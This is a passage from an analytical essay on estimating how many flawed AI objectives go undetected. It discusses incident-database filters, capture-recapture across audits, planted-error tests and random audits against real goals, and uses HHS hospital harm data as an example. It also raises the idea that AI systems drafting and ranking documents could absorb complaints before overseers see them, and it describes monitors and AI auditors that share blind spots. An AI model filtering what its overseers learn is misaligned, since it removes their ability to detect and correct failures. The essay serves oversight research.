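The hospital score is a less clear example of willing correction than the table suggests. The developer worked with the researchers, but when their study came out, New York's regulators told it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The parent company, UnitedHealth Group, said that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, the most important being the doctor's expertise. It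 also said that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as Government Technology reported. Both statements were accurate, but the researchers had objected to designing the score to predict cost, and the doctors had corrected only about a tenth of what they could have.

### What a list of discovered flaws cannot settle

We can compare these cases only because somebody discovered them. Suppose people in some country discover 20 flawed AI objectives in a year. The list could look exactly the same whether those 20 are 80% of 25 flaws, with 5 still hidden, or 2% of 1,000, with 980 still hidden.

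Institutions corrected the flaws on the list, but they took a long time. Optimists can cite the corrections and pessimists the delays, but neither shows how many flaws are missing from the list. Pessimists also can't treat the lack of evidence about hidden flaws as support, since a country with no hidden flaws would have no record of them either.

Public databases of AI failures have the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI caused it, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The losses multiply across the filters, so a dramatic failure with a 70% chance of passing each one has about a 12% chance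 of getting in, while a slow and diffuse harm with a 30% chance at each has only about a one in 1,400 chance.

One of their examples of the second kind is a credit score that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and nobody has identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

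Incident counts also need careful interpretation. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, one well-known database held 1,460 incidents and another held 9,218. They searched the smaller one for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because some described many people. A rising count can mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

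A better detector can reveal how much people had been missing. After AI systems became very good at finding security holes in software, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of these holes. The number disclosed more than doubled in 2026, and severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code turned up several times more often than before. This is only indirect evidence about flawed objectives, because software bugs are malfunctions and a bug that no attacker found may have done no harm. But programmers had been looking for these bugs for years with good tools, and few institutions look nearly as hard for flawed objectives.

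### Whether capable states fail less or only record less

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) asks what kind of country has few recorded AI failures. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor made the final decision but depended on officials who selected and drafted the documents he saw. Niu thinks AI systems that search, rank and draft could gain similar power. An efficient digital administration might then absorb complaints before they became public.

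Niu tested part of this with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, the smaller of the two databases above, recorded any incident for a country in a given year. The main predictor was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores a government's digital services from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the model was

chance of a recorded incident = country effect + b × last year's index + year trend

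The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, so b reflects what happened within a country as its index changed. Niu estimated b at −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations. A rise of 0.1 in the index was therefore associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident.

That effect is large but uncertain. With only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1 point. A second model, which uses odds instead of probabilities, gave a coefficient of −6.337 with a standard error of 3.190, so a rise of 0.1 in the index nearly halved the odds. This result was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the model used only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. Niu found no clear link between the index and the number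 of incidents per million people.

A simpler interpretation is that capable states have fewer failures, or fix them before anyone outside is harmed. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because an administration that solves its problems and one that hides them both leave a clean record. Niu is still suspicious because Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal both happened in countries with excellent digital services. But two scandals that became public are weak evidence of how many others stayed hidden.

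Another reason for doubt is that the database includes failures by private companies, and it is hard to see how better online government services would keep a carmaker's crash or a chatbot's bad advice out of the newspapers. Niu calls the analysis a "plausibility probe", which seems fair. To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would need to measure harm without waiting for somebody to report it, which they could do in at least three ways.

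### Comparing two incomplete audits

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without seeing most of them. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the ecologists have probably marked about a third of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

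Suppose one audit of an institution's AI systems finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second audit found 12 of the first audit's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, then its own 30 must be 30% of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two audits together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 are still unseen.

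This works only if the audits are independent, meaning that a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose instead that both auditors rely on the same metric and so tend to find the same flaws. They still find 40 and 30 flaws, but 24 are now on both lists.

| | Independent audits | Audits that rely on the same metric |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on both lists | 12 | 24 |
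| Different flaws found | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated number unseen | 42 | 4 |
| Actual number unseen, if there are 100 | 42 | 54 |

The second pair of auditors found fewer flaws, but their estimate suggests that they have found almost all of them. A manager who took their agreement as a sign of quality would stop looking. Flaws that neither audit could have found don't affect the estimate. If the institution also had 200 flaws like the waste in the school canteens, and neither auditor looked in the bins, the first pair would still estimate 100.

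Software engineers have used this method for decades, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that nobody knew the true number of defects in an early application to 13 review sessions, so the estimates could not yet be checked.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, did have the true number. The study tried to count what AI agents had done when their logs were incomplete. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, and deliberately crashed both log-forwarding programs at once. On average, about 7% of the actions were then missing from every log. A separate ledger, which the estimate did not use, listed all of them.

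Theodoro compared the logs with what the agents had left behind in the system, such as records they had changed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. When the estimate was based on the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The same crash had damaged both logs, so their agreement meant very little.

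The good result excludes 23 of the 300 planned runs, which Theodoro set aside mostly for timing problems. If those runs count as failures, the success rate is just under the 90% target. A simulation gives more cause for concern, because the interval contained the truth only 19% of the time when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that also left no trace in the final state. The interval was barely wider than before, so a reader would have had no warning.

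A study of AI auditors allows a similar check on faulty data, though flaws are harder to count than actions. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) put faults into 140 items of scientific data. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, an AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. They therefore had 45 in common, from which capture-recapture would estimate a total of 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133. That is close to the true 140, probably because the program and the AI auditor looked for different things.

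Using the same kind of AI auditor again helps less. When Dong had one read computer programs with hidden defects, a single reading caught 10.7% of the defects. If the readings were independent, eight would catch about 60%. They caught 30%, because they kept missing the same defects. Different AI models can share blind spots too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Likewise, if an AI company's safety studies all share an assumption, they can all miss the same flaws.

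### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An institution that tests its reviewers with known errors can also use the results to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a ministry hides 20 errors in a batch of contracts drafted by AI. Its reviewers find 15 of them (75%), along with 30 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were 40 real errors and 10 are left. But real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If the reviewers found only a quarter of the real errors, there were 120, and 90 are left.

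So the tester's choice of which errors to plant matters a great deal. Dong also prepared reports of scientific results with known faults. 49 of them disagreed with their own results file or with the log of the computer run. In another 25, the result was wrong but the report, results file and log all agreed.

| | Documents disagree (49 reports) | Documents agree on a wrong result (25 reports) |
|---|---|---|
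| Flagged by a program that traces each number to its source | 49 | 0 |
| Flagged by an AI auditor | Not compared here | 23 |

A laboratory that tested the tracing program only on the first kind of report would think it was perfect. The program checks whether a number matches its source, which is a proxy for whether the number is true. The AI auditor did much better on the second kind of report, though it gave no sound reason for two of its 23 flags.

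Another of Dong's results is more relevant to flawed objectives. Three groups of AI auditors read 110 defective programs, 57 of which no auditor caught. Two AI raters judged that 44 of the 57 failed on a point that the written specification had left open. One rater had also run the research, so the figure is provisional. But it makes sense that an auditor who compares a program with its specification would tend to miss what the specification leaves out.

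A test also needs some error-free work to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. In Dong's study of scientific code, an AI auditor flagged 73% of the faulty programs, but also 36% of the correct ones. If 50 programs in 1,000 are faulty, this auditor raises about 36 justified alarms and 342 false ones. People who have to check all 378 will soon start to skip them. The tester's answer key may also be wrong. Dong found that some flags on supposedly clean data and reports pointed to real defects introduced during preparation.

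To test for a flawed objective, an institution would have to plant a harm instead of a wrong number. The school district could serve a cheap, safe, punctual and deliberately tasteless lunch at three schools for a day and see whether the board heard about it. But the district could only run this test if it had already thought of taste as something that might go wrong, and nobody could responsibly plant a harm such as a wrongly stopped childcare benefit.

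### Checking a random sample against the real goal

Auditors don't need to guess the flaw if they can measure the goal itself. After lunch, the district could pick 100 trays at random and count how many are still mostly full. If 50 are, the share for the whole district is probably between 40% and 60%. The board could do this without understanding the scoring rule or suspecting the supplier, as long as it remembered that the lunches are meant to be eaten.

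American hospitals provide a real example that doesn't involve AI. They keep their own systems for recording when care harms a patient, and the inspector general's office at HHS (HHS OIG) wanted to know how much these systems missed. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the office took a random sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and reviewed their medical records in two stages to find cases of harm. It then asked the hospitals which of these cases they had recorded.

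HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals had missed half of the harm events. The reason was often a narrow definition of harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not think the event counted as harm, and in another 18% recording it was not standard practice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Better-trained or more honest staff using the same definitions would still have missed many of these cases.

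Hospitals were also no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm. This counts against the objection that people will find the flaws that matter because serious harm attracts attention, although severe injuries may have prompted a response outside these systems. Hospitals investigated few of the cases they recorded, and even fewer led to improvements.

Regulators learned of even fewer cases. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded cases in the sample to an outside authority, and hospitals reported five of those 15, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. So for every 100 cases of harm, hospitals recorded about 51 and reported roughly 3 under those rules. The reports alone would have been a very poor guide to hospital safety.

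The same audits also support a more optimistic view. HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harm, and by its 2025 report the figure was 49%. Only an independent count could show that hospitals had become better at noticing harm, because a rise in recorded cases could also have looked like a decline in safety. Similar progress in audits of AI systems, on harms that the institutions did not track, would be strong evidence against the selection argument.

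Such audits take time and money. The report on what the hospitals had missed came out about seven years after the patients in this sample left hospital, and an AI system may change many times in seven years. The auditors also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the system they are auditing. Medical records worked fairly well, but could not reveal harm that nobody had written down. A welfare agency can use payslips, but nobody yet has a comparable measure for the safety of a new AI model or for the factories in Christiano's scenario.

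Even a good audit only helps if somebody acts on it. HHS OIG made four recommendations after finding that hospitals missed half of all harm, and it lists all four as unimplemented. It recommended, for example, that the federal agency that runs Medicare make sure its inspectors prioritize the rule that holds hospitals accountable for patient harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025.
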